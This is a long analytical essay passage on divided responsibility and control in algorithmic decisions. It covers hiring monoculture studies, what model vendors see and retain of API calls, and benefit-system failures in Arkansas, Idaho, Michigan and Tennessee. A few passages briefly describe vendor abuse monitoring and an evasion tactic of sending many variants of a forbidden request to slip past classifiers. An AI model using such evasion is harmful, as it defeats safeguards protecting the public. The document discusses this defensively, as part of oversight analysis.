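The discursive dilemma is more controversial. Pettit holds that no committee member is responsible, because each opposed the result. Braham and van Hees reply that a member could have prevented it by voting against her honest view on one question. Whether there is a void here depends on whether people can reasonably be expected to vote insincerely. It seems better to ask the county committee's members to change the voting rule, which they could do openly.

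Another kind of void can arise when everyone involved has a false but justified belief. Braham and van Hees think this is rare in committees but concede that their reasons are less convincing elsewhere. It is probably more common in supply chains because of the accountability horizon. However, Thompson's point about ignorance limits when such a belief counts as an excuse. The integrator should have expected that some employer would eventually change its payslips.

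Braham and van Hees also prove that no decision procedure can have all three of the following properties:

- No one person can force every possible outcome.
- There are never any responsibility voids.
- Everyone who is responsible for any feature of an outcome is responsible for the same features.

If a procedure lacks the last property, they call responsibility "fragmented". They would accept fragmentation to avoid voids, which would let culpable managers escape responsibility after disasters such as the Bhopal gas leak. The theorem shows only that each procedure could produce a void or fragmentation in some circumstances, which may never arise. Fragmentation would often be acceptable in the county's case, where the county would answer for the threshold and the data broker for its outdated records. It becomes a problem when each party's share is small and nobody answers for the rest. *Responsibility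 Gaps* (Da Silva 2024) describes similar arguments about the Exxon Valdez oil spill, where individuals were responsible for the crash but their combined responsibility seemed too small for the harm.

### Dispersed power as a safeguard

There is a case for keeping control out of any one party's hands, although this test has so far treated a lack of control as a defect. Braham and van Hees reject giving one person the power to decide everything, even though it would make responsibility perfectly clear, because the group would lose the knowledge and representation that participation brings and because they think such a concentration of power is bad in itself. The constitutional separation of powers rests on a similar idea, that officials who need one another's agreement find it harder to abuse their positions.

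Suppose a county official wants to withhold payments from a neighbourhood that votes for her opponents. If the county ran every part of the system, she would need only her own staff to cooperate. If the integrator has to change the scoring model, it can refuse, and model vendors have sometimes refused uses that a government wanted. If four parties can each block the change, and each independently has a 50% chance of doing so, the probability that at least one blocks it is about 94%.

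The same vetoes would also make good changes harder. A repair that needs the agreement of four parties, each 90% likely to give it, has only a 66% chance of going ahead. Vetoes protect the current state of the system, whether it is good or bad, so they are most valuable when the system works well and someone wants to misuse it.

Vetoes also protect people only if the party holding the veto can see what is going on. The model vendor, three steps away from the county, would see only payslips passing through its model and would have no reason to object. Several vetoes may also amount to one if all the suppliers depend on the same customer.

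To keep the protection without blocking repairs, the parties could let any one of them suspend automatic holds but require everyone's agreement for a new use of the system. This works only if they decide in advance what happens after a suspension. If caseworkers take over, applicants wait a few extra days, but if payments stop, a single supplier could leave all the county's claimants without money.

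### Outcomes that no deployer chooses

The test can be applied to one system at a time, but some harms come from many systems together. Suppose that ten employers each reject 70% of applicants. If their decisions are independent, a person who applies to all ten has about a 2.8% chance (0.7¹⁰) of being rejected by every one. If all ten use the same screen with the same settings, the chance is 70%. Each employer rejects the same share of applicants in both cases, so none could tell from its own records which case it was in.

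Researchers call the use of the same or similar algorithms by many decision-makers "algorithmic monoculture". *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures its effect by dividing the share of people who fail with every decision-maker by the share expected if the decisions were independent. A result of 1 means the decisions look independent. The ten identical screens would score about 25.

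Researchers tested whether models that share components fail the same people more often. On credit and census data, they trained several models for different prediction tasks, sometimes on the same people's records and sometimes on separate samples. Models that shared training records generally failed the same individuals more often, although their overall accuracy was nearly identical. The effect was stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that compares only groups could miss it.

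In image tasks, models built on a shared foundation model failed the same people less often than models trained from scratch, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. But in both image and language tasks, results were more uniform when developers left the shared model unchanged and trained only a small final layer than when they adjusted the whole model. These were benchmark experiments, such as predicting whether a celebrity in a photograph wears earrings, so they do not show how often real applicants face rejection everywhere.

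*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzes about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The data come from pymetrics, a vendor whose applicants play online games that measure traits such as planning and willingness to take risks. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were not recommended for any. If the decisions were independent and each had the vendor's average rejection rate of 42%, that share would be about 3%. The paper's own baseline uses each position's actual rejection rate, and the observed share was significantly higher than that baseline at every number of applications. Only 522 people applied to ten positions, and 4% of them, about 20 people, were rejected by all ten.

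For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study in which researchers sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. Rejections in that study matched what independent decisions would produce. This suggests that the common vendor caused the excess, but the résumés in the earlier study were designed to be equally appealing, which left employers little to agree about. Real applicants differ, and separate human recruiters might also have agreed about who was weakest. Bommasani and colleagues could not rule this out because they had no independent measure of applicants' quality. They also did not know how employers used the recommendations, although they think most applicants who were not recommended were rejected.

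In a simulation, the researchers scored 939 of the applicants with 495 of the vendor's models, and every applicant would have got a recommendation from at least 52. But when the researchers limited the simulation to positions that applicants might plausibly consider, people needed 25 applications to bring their chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions had been independent.

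Buying large language models from different vendors may do little to help employers avoid the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more, even when they came from different companies. The researchers then simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the employers had chosen independently, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. The simulation gave every employer the same job description, which probably made the overlap larger than it would be among employers with different needs.

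Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, looked for the source of this agreement. They compared the base versions of ten open-weight models from different providers with their post-trained versions, which were further trained to act as assistants. Each model chose between two synthetic job applicants, and the researchers varied the name and graduation date of one to signal race, sex and age. The ten base models unanimously rejected 5.6% of applicants, and the ten post-trained models unanimously rejected 17.3%.

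The post-trained models also relied more on skills and experience, which probably explains much of their agreement and is what an employer would want. But they were 3.6% less likely than the base models to call back older applicants, and the share of applicants rejected by all ten ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups. The applicants were synthetic and the models were small enough to run on a single graphics processor, so the figures may not apply to the products that employers buy.

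It is less clear that monoculture harms the labour market as a whole. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show that a shared algorithm can make each firm's assessments more accurate and still lower the overall quality of decisions, because firms that use the same ranking share its mistakes, while separate assessors make different ones. As Kim and colleagues report, Peng and Garg argue that monoculture can benefit applicants on average, since about the same number of people get jobs and those with several offers have more choice. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the welfare loss in one model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there, but leaves open whether this holds in other models. These results concern averages, so monoculture could still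 seriously harm the people whom every employer rejects.

The result of the three-step test depends on why the employers' screens agree. If one of the ten employers with identical screens switched to an independent one that also rejected 70%, the share rejected everywhere would fall from 70% to 49%. Each employer therefore has some power over the outcome, but it cannot see where else its applicants applied, and it would bear the cost of switching alone. A common vendor is better placed, since Pymetrics built the models for all its customers and gave each applicant a single identifier across them, which is how the researchers could detect the pattern. If the employers instead use models from different companies that happen to agree, no single firm has the records to notice the problem or the power to change more than its own part, so nobody controls how many people are rejected everywhere.

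## Checking what a model vendor can see of its customers' use

A reviewer who tests for joint control has to find out what each party knows. A model vendor seems likely to know a lot, since it handles every call to a model it hosts. To check, the reviewer can trace one call and record what reaches the vendor and what does not.

### One résumé and one call

Suppose a haulage company advertises for a warehouse supervisor. Its recruitment software comes from an integrator, which uses a hosted language model to score each résumé from 0 to 100. When an applicant uploads her résumé, six things happen:

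1. The integrator's software writes a prompt, the text that the model will respond to. It combines the integrator's standing instructions, the company's job description and the résumé.
2. The software sends the prompt to the vendor's application programming interface (API), the entry point through which other programs use the model. It attaches a key that identifies the integrator's account.
3. The model produces an output, in this case a score of 62 and two sentences of reasons. The vendor may run classifiers, programs that look for prohibited uses, on the prompt and the output.
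4. The vendor sends the output back and records the size of the call for billing.
5. The integrator's software compares 62 with the company's threshold of 70 and lists the applicant as not recommended.
6. A recruiter looks through the list, or doesn't, and the company sends a rejection.

The vendor takes part only in steps 2 to 4. Cobbe and colleagues draw a similar, simplified chain in which only two of the five data transfers, the request and the reply, involve the AI provider.

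In this case, the prompt contains the applicant's name, her work history and probably the name of the employer. The vendor also has the integrator's account details. OpenAI keeps what it calls system data, which covers account information, usage statistics, billing, support requests and the output schema, a template listing the fields for the model to fill in. If a field is named "interview", the vendor could guess what the product is for without reading a résumé.

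The vendor does not receive the threshold, the recruiter's review, the final decision or any information about what happened to the applicant. Suppose she sends the same résumé to a second company, which uses the same software for the same kind of job but interviews everyone who scores above 60, and she gets an interview. The vendor's records of the two calls would be almost identical, although the outcomes were opposite.

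Even with a complete log of scores, the vendor could not determine whether the screening disadvantages women, because that depends on the threshold the employer sets. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, 50 men and 48 women score above 60, and 20 men and 10 women score above 80. Women pass at 96% of the men's rate if the threshold is 60, but at half the men's rate if it is 80.

The vendor would receive the threshold with every call if an integrator wrote it into the prompt. The vendor also receives more when the model does more of the work. If the model acts as an AI agent that drafts the rejection and instructs an email program to send it, that instruction is part of the output. But the vendor still would not know whether the applicant found another job or whether she was the best candidate.

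The missing records usually exist elsewhere. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes an invented health system where a language model drafts notes and follow-up plans after patients' visits. Months later, the patient safety office notices delays in following up abnormal test results. To investigate, it needs to know which model version and prompt templates were in use and how often doctors accepted drafts almost unedited. These details are scattered across the software supplier's documents, the settings of the records system and emails. The vendor of the underlying model could supply at most a small part of them, and it would have no reason to suspect a problem, since each draft might look reasonable on its own.

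### How long the vendor keeps the call

A vendor might keep a customer's API calls only briefly, and its staff might never read them. By default, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and outputs, for up to 30 days. It keeps them longer if the law requires this or if it needs them to protect its services or other people. OpenAI does not train its models on API data unless the customer opts in.

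Anthropic's terms are less clear. Its *API and data retention* (November 2026 version) says the company does not keep prompts and outputs by default, except for its most capable models. But its *How long do you store my organization’s data?* (June 2026 version) promised only to delete them within 30 days. An integrator should get the period that applies to it in writing. If Anthropic's classifiers flag a conversation, the company may keep it for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven.

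Some customers can get zero data retention, a stricter arrangement under which the vendor does not store prompts or outputs once it has returned the answer. Anthropic and OpenAI both require their approval for it. The vendor still receives the whole résumé, and its classifiers can still check each call as it happens, but it mostly loses the ability to go back to a call or compare it with others. Even under these agreements, Anthropic keeps its classifiers' results and may keep flagged content, and OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse.

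Zero retention also shifts some oversight to the customer. OpenAI makes customers with this arrangement responsible for ensuring that their own users follow OpenAI's policies. In the résumé example, that duty would fall on the integrator, which may know little about how each employer uses the scores.

A zero-retention agreement may not cover every feature a product uses. For example, an integrator could save money by having the model score each day's résumés overnight in a batch. Anthropic keeps data from batch processing for 29 days, even if the customer has a zero-retention agreement. So the reviewer should ask which features the product uses as well as which agreement the integrator signed.

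### Resale, integrators and open weights

When a customer reaches a model through a cloud company, the model vendor may receive no prompts. Amazon Web Services (AWS) resells access to many vendors' models through Amazon Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data protection*, AWS copies each vendor's model and software into accounts that the vendor cannot enter, so the vendor cannot read customers' prompts or the service's logs. Microsoft has a similar arrangement for OpenAI's models. Microsoft's systems and staff analyse prompts for signs of abuse, and Singh (2025), a Microsoft employee, wrote in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025* that OpenAI had no access to the stored prompts.

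These arrangements can change within months. In June 2026, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers who wanted Anthropic's new model through Bedrock had to agree to send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic. By November, according to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS kept this data for up to 30 days, did any human review that Anthropic required, and shared no content with model vendors. In June, AWS also reserved the right to give vendors statistics from its classifiers, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. A November version of that page, for AWS's European cloud, no longer mentions this.

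Who can see the data depends on which product the integrator uses, even within one cloud company. Amazon sells Anthropic's models through Bedrock, where AWS processes the data, and through Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic does. Google also offers two versions, one that it manages and one that Anthropic manages. The reviewer therefore needs the name of the product, which should be on the integrator's bill.

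An integrator hides the deployer from the vendor even when it calls the vendor directly, because one account may serve hundreds of employers and the key identifies only the integrator. Anthropic lets integrators send it profiles of their own customers, but these contain no prompts or outputs. Information often passes more easily from vendor to deployer. Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, tells customers in its *Extended AI Features* that zero retention is not available for one Anthropic model and that human review is possible, and it lets each customer's administrator decide whether to turn the model on.

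When an integrator runs an open-weight model on its own machines, nothing goes back to the vendor. The vendor can count downloads, but one download could serve a student or a thousand employers. A host that rents out the model might see the calls, but it may not keep them. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that the company stores flagged calls to OpenAI's models for up to 30 days, except for four models, all open-weight.

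| How the integrator uses the model | What the model vendor receives | Who keeps the prompt and output |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's API on standard terms | Prompt, output and account data | The vendor, for up to 30 days at OpenAI |
| Vendor's API with zero retention | The same | Nobody at the vendor, apart from exceptions such as flagged content at Anthropic |
| Amazon Bedrock | No prompts or outputs | AWS keeps every call, flagged calls only or nothing, depending on the model |
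| Open-weight copy on the integrator's machines | Nothing | The integrator, for as long as it likes |

### What vendors learn from aggregate studies

Vendors also study how people use their models in general. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes Anthropic's method. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. Software then groups similar summaries, and the model writes a title and description for each group. The system discards groups that come from too few people, so staff see general topics and do not read conversations. The researchers first applied this method to a million conversations from the free and Pro versions of Anthropic's chat assistant, which included no calls from products that other companies had built.

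Anthropic later extended the method to its business customers in its September 2025 *Anthropic Economic Index* report, which analysed about a million records of calls to the company's own API. The report classed 77% of the calls as automation, meaning that the customer had handed the model a task to complete, compared with about half of conversations in the chat assistant. The résumé call would probably be classed as automation too, because the integrator's software sends one request and uses the response. But the label describes only the exchange between that software and the model, so it would be the same even if the employer's recruiters checked every score by hand.

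OpenAI's main study would have missed the résumé call because it covered only consumer accounts. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used automated classifiers to sort about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. They left out deleted conversations and users who had opted out of training or gave their age as under 18. They found that about 73% of messages were unrelated to work by the end of the period. The study is good evidence of what people ask a chatbot, but it doesn't cover decision systems built on the same models.

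Vendors also publish reports on misuse they have detected. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic described North Korean workers who had used its model to invent professional backgrounds and pass coding tests for remote jobs, and a criminal who had used it to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand payment. These cases show that a vendor can sometimes work out a user's purpose from its logs, at least when the user is trying to deceive or attack someone. They don't show how much misuse goes undetected. This kind of monitoring is unlikely to detect an employer that relies too heavily on a poor ranking, because the employer isn't behaving like an attacker.

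### What vendors disclose about use

Outsiders know less than vendors do about how customers use a model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each covering one kind of information a company could publish. Of these, 36 concern what happens after a company releases its model, including how much people use it, what they use it for, which countries they live in, and who the largest business and government customers are.

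The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.7 in 2025. Wan and colleagues find that companies are most opaque about two aspects of downstream use, data on how people use the models and the resulting impact on the economy, and about training data and the computing power used for training.

Part of the fall since 2024 probably comes from changes in how the researchers measured transparency. For 2025, they rewrote many indicators, added new companies, and gathered the information themselves for six companies, most of which had not submitted reports. Still, most companies scored in both years lost points, from 2 for Amazon to 37 for Mistral, and some companies had stopped publishing certain information.

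Confidentiality towards business customers does not seem to be the whole explanation, since a vendor can publish totals without naming any customer. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses were also consistently more open than the rest, and IBM scored 95, the highest in the history of the index. These are overall scores, so they don't prove that such companies are more open about downstream use.

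The index measures what companies publish, not what they know. Several indicators cover only the channels for which a company has usage data, since it may have none for some of the others. Even a perfect score would help little with the résumé case, because none of the 36 indicators covers what thresholds customers apply, how often their staff overrule the model, or what happens to the people it scores.

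### Confidentiality against oversight

Vendors have a serious argument for keeping data, because some attacks become visible only across many calls, as Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains. For example, someone might send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one will get through. A classifier that checks each call without storing it could miss the pattern. Anthropic gives this reason for requiring 30 days of retention for its most capable models, beginning with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Its staff cannot read the stored conversations by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can in cases such as when a classifier flags one. A log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access.

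Many customers objected. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, banks, hospitals and law firms must follow rules about who may see certain information, and some want their own staff to do any human review. Letting another company hold sensitive data also means notifying clients and changing contracts.

By contrast, OpenAI announced a system in August 2026 that compares related calls without letting its staff see them, as Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the content stays in storage the customer controls, or on OpenAI's machines under encryption keys only the customer holds. If automated checks find a risk, OpenAI learns the risk's category and severity. The customer gets the full alert and can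 choose to share more, for instance to appeal.

Anthropic has since announced a similar compromise, in which the customer can keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account and Anthropic's automated systems send warnings to the customer's staff. Until that is ready, eligible customers can use some of the newest models with zero retention, though this option is due to end on Bedrock after 31 December 2026.

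These designs could settle much of the conflict over attacks and weapons, if they work as described. But customers still depend on the vendor's permission. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for a particular model, with written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks.

The compromise does much less for the people whom decision systems judge. The automated checks look for signs such as stolen passwords or attempts to develop weapons, and neither company lists unfair scoring among its examples. Keeping more data would not solve this alone, because the vendor never receives the thresholds or decisions. A vendor that kept every call could in principle notice that the same person scores badly with many employers, but it would have to track named applicants across companies that never agreed to share data about them. Most applicants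 would probably object to that.

Vendors can learn about some faults without seeing anyone's data. A vendor could give its model thousands of invented résumés that differ only in the applicant's name or age and compare the scores. Bone and her colleagues tested open-weight models in much this way. Such a test would miss faults caused by an integrator's instructions or an employer's threshold, so someone would also have to test the finished product.

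### Which components of control remain

A vendor that cannot see its customers' decisions can still change a model it hosts or stop a customer's calls. Under OpenAI's new system, the vendor could stop calls knowing only the category and severity of a warning. Zero retention does not remove this power. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, all traffic under the temporary arrangement remains subject to the company's usage policy, real-time classifiers and enforcement.

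The vendor, the integrator and the employer share the power to set aims. The vendor decides which uses to forbid and what its model tends to prefer when it compares two people, the integrator writes the instructions, and the employer chooses the threshold. The vendor cannot correct an individual decision, because it doesn't know that there was one. If the rejected applicant wrote to Anthropic, she would probably not get far, because under Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* the company that built an app on Anthropic's model is the "controller" of her data and Anthropic only processes it. In data protection law, "controller" means whoever decides why and how to use personal data, so the term does not imply that the company controls the model.

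The vendor of a hosted model may therefore be the only party able to fix a fault that it cannot detect. In the résumé example, the employer would have to discover that experienced supervisors get low scores, and the integrator would have to show the vendor which prompts produce them. The vendor may have deleted its copies of the prompts and outputs, so this works only if the integrator has kept them, along with the name of the model version, and the employer has kept a record of its recruiters' decisions.

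## Checking whether a public agency can explain a system it bought

Unlike a vendor, a deployer sees every decision but may not know how the software produced it. For a public agency, this is also a legal problem. Under the US Constitution's guarantee of due process, a state that cuts someone's benefits must tell them why and give them a fair chance to object, and it can't do either if its staff don't know the reason.

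A reviewer can test an agency on one past decision, ideally one that somebody has complained about. The staff should try to do three things without calling the vendor:

- Say why this person got this result, in terms of facts about her and the rules that the system applied to them.
- Reproduce the result from the agency's own records.
- Correct it, both for her and for everyone else affected by the same fault.

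The first two show whether the agency can see what the system does, and the third shows whether it can correct a decision and change the system. An agency that needs the vendor's help may still have control if the contract obliges the vendor to give that help quickly. But the reviewer should check that the vendor has the answer, because sometimes nobody does.

### Home-care hours in Arkansas

Medicaid is the health insurance programme that the federal government and the states run for people with low incomes. In Arkansas it pays for carers who help elderly and disabled people at home. Nurses used to visit each applicant and decide how many hours of care to allow. From 2013 they used an assessment of more than 280 questions, and in January 2016 the state's Department of Human Services began using an algorithm to set the hours.

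Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a leaflet by the lawyers who sued the state over the change, explains how the algorithm worked. It sorted people into 23 groups by their diagnoses, their treatments and how much help they needed with tasks such as eating and getting out of bed. The department set a fixed number of weekly hours for each group, and nurses could no longer adjust it. Because the hours changed only from one group to the next, a single missing diagnosis could reduce someone's care by several hours a week.

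*Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (Brown, Richardson and colleagues, 2020) describes how a new system in Arkansas cut Bradley Ledgerwood's home care from 56 hours a week to 32. Ledgerwood has cerebral palsy, and his condition had not changed. In May 2016 the state's Department of Human Services found that 47% of the people on the programme, about 4,000, had lost hours. The department kept no regular statistics on these losses, and it gave the court no figures on the size of the cuts or on who had gained hours.

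The department could not explain the results. According to Legal Aid, the director of the responsible division and his senior staff testified that they did not understand the algorithm and knew of nobody in the department who could explain it. The algorithm was 16 pages long and Legal Aid printed part of it in the leaflet, so secrecy was not the obstacle.

The department could not reliably reproduce the results either. It admitted in court documents that it had lost the data behind each group's hours. It had also hired a software vendor to program the algorithm. During a federal trial in 2016, the founder of the grouping method worked out the result for one client, and it differed from the result the department's software gave.

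According to The Markup's *Can a Robot Decide My Medical Treatment?* (2020), the vendor had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which lowered the hours of hundreds of people. The beneficiaries' lawyers discovered this through the lawsuit. Until then, it seems that nobody knew enough to correct the system. The vendor had the code but apparently did not know it was wrong, and the founder knew what the code should do but had not checked whether it did. Together they knew enough to find the error, but they did not combine what they knew until the lawsuit forced them to.

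The department could correct individual decisions on appeal. Ledgerwood won his appeal in June 2016, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit*, and the federal court then dismissed him from the case. The family of the other plaintiff, 90-year-old Ethel Jacobs, dropped her appeal so that the lawsuit could continue. Tech Policy Press' *Automation and the Fight for Care* points out that a successful appeal leaves the algorithm unchanged, so the next person has to appeal over the same problem.

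Stopping the system was harder. The federal judge ruled that the department had not given people adequate notice of how it was setting their hours. In May 2018 a state judge barred the department from using the algorithm until it had adopted it through a proper rule-making process, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*. The state could not go back to letting nurses decide, because the federal agency that oversees Medicaid told it that it would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", as the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool* reported. For a time the state had no method that both the court and the federal government would accept. It brought the algorithm back under an emergency rule. The judge held the department in contempt, but the state's Supreme Court overturned his order, according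 to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette.

The department wanted an algorithm because it believed nurses' decisions were open to favouritism, although the people who lost hours said there was no evidence of this. Brant Fries of the University of Michigan, who founded the grouping method, also defends it. In IHPI's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, a news report extract on the site of a health policy institute at the same university, he argues that the method spreads a limited budget in a way that studies support. He agrees that most people could not easily understand it but doesn't consider this a problem, saying that his washing machine isn't simple either.

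The washing machine comparison is weak because the owner can see whether the clothes are clean, while Ledgerwood could not tell from the number 32 whether the state had judged his needs differently or the vendor had made a mistake. Fries also said that he had advised Arkansas to phase in the changes and let staff adjust the results, and that officials did not listen. If the nurses had kept that power, they could have restored some of the missing hours without understanding the algorithm.

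Arkansas moved to a new system in 2019. The lawyer who led the case told The Markup that the new system removed about 30% of the people who had previously been eligible. That figure comes from an opponent of the system and does not show whether another error or a stricter policy caused the removals.

### Disability budgets and trade secrets in Idaho

Idaho's Medicaid programme gives adults with developmental disabilities an annual budget for care at home. In 2011 the state started using a new formula to set these budgets, and some fell by as much as 42%. Unlike Arkansas, Idaho had built its tool in-house. But when people asked how the state had calculated their budgets, it told them the formula was a trade secret, according to a lawyer for the ACLU, the civil liberties group that sued the state. Within a few weeks of the lawsuit, the judge ordered Idaho to disclose the formula.

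The formula was simple arithmetic. *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, explains it step by step. An assessor employed by a contractor visited each person, filled in a form about their needs and typed the answers into a spreadsheet. The spreadsheet started from a fixed amount and added or subtracted a sum for each answer, so anyone with the table of amounts could have reproduced a person's budget on a calculator. One woman's budget started at $24,476.75, fell by $3,190.68 because of her age and rose by $8,881.87 because of where she lived, before further adjustments.

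The main problem was the amounts in the table. To calculate them, the state started with 3,512 records from 2009 and 2010 and threw out about 1,300 that were plainly wrong. Many of the rest lacked information or had identity numbers that matched nobody, and one listed a budget of $24 million. The statistical software could use only 733 records, about a fifth of the original set. The court put the share of unused records at 66%, apparently without counting the first 1,300.

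The state argued that 733 was still a large enough sample. The judge replied that so many known errors suggested undiscovered ones, and one region was already known to be underrepresented. The state itself estimated that the tool gave up to 15% of participants too little money. When people had asked an official to reconsider their budgets, the official had raised 62% of them. That rate may not hold for all budgets, since people with a good case were probably more likely to ask. The state then abolished this kind of review.

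Idaho had most of the components of control but did not use them. It knew it should recalculate the amounts every year but did not, and it had never checked how many people received too little. A manager testified that the state had meant to test the tool regularly but stopped because of legal advice during the lawsuit. Staff who heard appeals could not change a budget, only uphold the decision or send it back. Managers could raise a budget for "health and safety", but no rule defined the term, and the state gave no reasons when it refused. The judge ruled that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits, and ordered the state to improve and test it.

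One part of the process did belong to an outside company, Houghton Mifflin Harcourt, which published the 20-page booklet of questions that the assessors used. The scores affected people's budgets by thousands of dollars. The state let people look at the questions and their scores but did not let them copy the booklet or use it at an appeal hearing. The publisher said that copying would cost it a lot of money, and that people who knew the questions could prepare their answers.

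The judge applied a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 US Supreme Court decision. Under that test, a court weighs what the person could lose, how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake and how much another safeguard would help, and the cost to the government. A wrong score could cut the care that someone lived on, and the assessors copied scores by hand from one page to another. Participants could not prove a mistake in a booklet they could not show at the hearing. The judge therefore ruled for them, but he also suggested ways to protect the publisher, such as disclosing only the scoring pages and ordering people to keep them confidential.

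This compromise separates access to a system's details from the right to publish them, which trade secrecy claims tend to treat as one. A person who wants to challenge her own score needs the questions, her answers and the scoring rules, but she doesn't need the right to publish them. A company can therefore keep its market while the agency explains the result. But the compromise works only if the company agrees to it or the agency can do without the company.

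Idaho's attempt to replace the tool showed how hard this can be. As part of a settlement, the state planned to use a different assessment, the Supports Intensity Scale. The American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities (AAIDD) owns the scale, and its contract was with Liberty Healthcare, another of the state's vendors, not with the state. The participants' lawyers asked that people facing a cut be allowed to see the user's manual, which tells assessors how to score each answer. AAIDD was selling the manual on its public website, but the state told the court that AAIDD was "unwilling to permit" the disclosure "under any circumstances". In April 2023, AAIDD gave notice that it would not renew its contract.

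In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2023), the state asked the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho to keep the manual from participants. The court refused because, without the manual, the assessment was a "black box" to the people it scored. The magistrate judge noted that the state, not AAIDD, had the duty to explain. As an alternative, she suggested providing independent assessors who had access to the manual and could help people challenge their scores.

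Idaho had therefore replaced a bad formula that it owned with an assessment that it could lose if it obeyed the court. It could explain each result from the old formula, though it had not checked whether the amounts made sense. The scoring rules for the new assessment belonged to a supplier two contracts away, which could stop the whole system by withdrawing. An agency that buys a better tool should check that it can disclose enough of it to satisfy a court before giving up the old one.

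### Automated fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced its system, MiDAS, in October 2013 to process claims and detect fraud. When a claimant's information did not match an employer's, MiDAS sent the claimant an online questionnaire. If she did not answer within ten days, the system could issue a finding of fraud without an employee reviewing her case. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer used. The state could then demand the benefits back, plus a penalty of four times the amount, and take the money from people's wages and tax refunds.

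The 93% error rate often quoted for these findings comes from the state's review of 22,427 findings that the software had made entirely by itself, of which the state reversed 20,965. People often quote the rate without saying which findings it covers. Brown and colleagues cite an article that gives it shortly after a figure of roughly 48,000 fraud accusations, so a reader might conclude that about 45,000 of them were false. A fuller review in 2017 found that 85% of about 40,000 fully automated findings were wrong, as were 44% of about 22,600 findings in which employees had played some part.

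The error rate was much lower when employees were involved, but they may have handled clearer cases, and they were still wrong almost half the time. Part of the reason may be that they relied on the same data and rules as the decisions made without them. For instance, MiDAS could spread a person's earnings evenly over a whole quarter, which made it look as if she had worked during weeks when she was unemployed.

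Claimants who sued agency officials and three companies said that Fast Enterprises configured the system, SAS Institute supplied fraud-detection software, and CSG Government Solutions helped manage the project. Their claims concern legal fault, which is a separate question from control. The agency had a good deal of control. It chose to let the software issue findings unattended, ended the practice in August 2015, and later reviewed the cases and reversed the wrong ones.

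For almost two years the agency did not know its own error rate, and the vendors do not seem to have known it either. Any party could have found the problem by asking an experienced employee to check a hundred findings. At an error rate of 85%, even ten would almost certainly have been enough. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit over the false accusations.

### Medicaid eligibility in Tennessee

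In 2019, Tennessee's Medicaid agency, TennCare, began using a new eligibility system that the consulting firm Deloitte had built at a cost of several hundred million dollars. People who lost their coverage sued the agency's director, but not Deloitte, in 2020. In August 2024 a federal judge, Waverly Crenshaw, ruled that the agency had broken federal Medicaid law and violated people's right to due process. He found that the system had sometimes loaded the wrong data, placed people in the wrong households and failed to consider every category under which they might qualify.

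One family's case shows how hard it can be to divide responsibility for such errors. In *Medicaid for millions in America hinges on Deloitte-run systems plagued by errors*, Pradhan and Liss report that an agency official said in a court declaration that TennCare and Deloitte had together "designed rules to govern the logic of conversion", meaning the transfer of records from the old system to the new one. During the transfer, the system wrongly merged the family with another. The official also blamed a typing error a worker made in 2017. Davis, the mother, eventually regained her coverage, but she became pregnant before she could rebook the surgeries she had missed, and later developed a dangerous complication.

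The agency could explain this error once it looked. Its official traced the merged records to the transfer and the typing error, which is more than Arkansas managed with its algorithm. But she did so in a legal declaration, after the family had gone without coverage. The agency could restore one family's coverage, but it had no reliable way to find the other families affected by the same rule. To repair the fault for everyone, it would also need Deloitte's programmers to change the software, so the two organisations shared the power to change the system.

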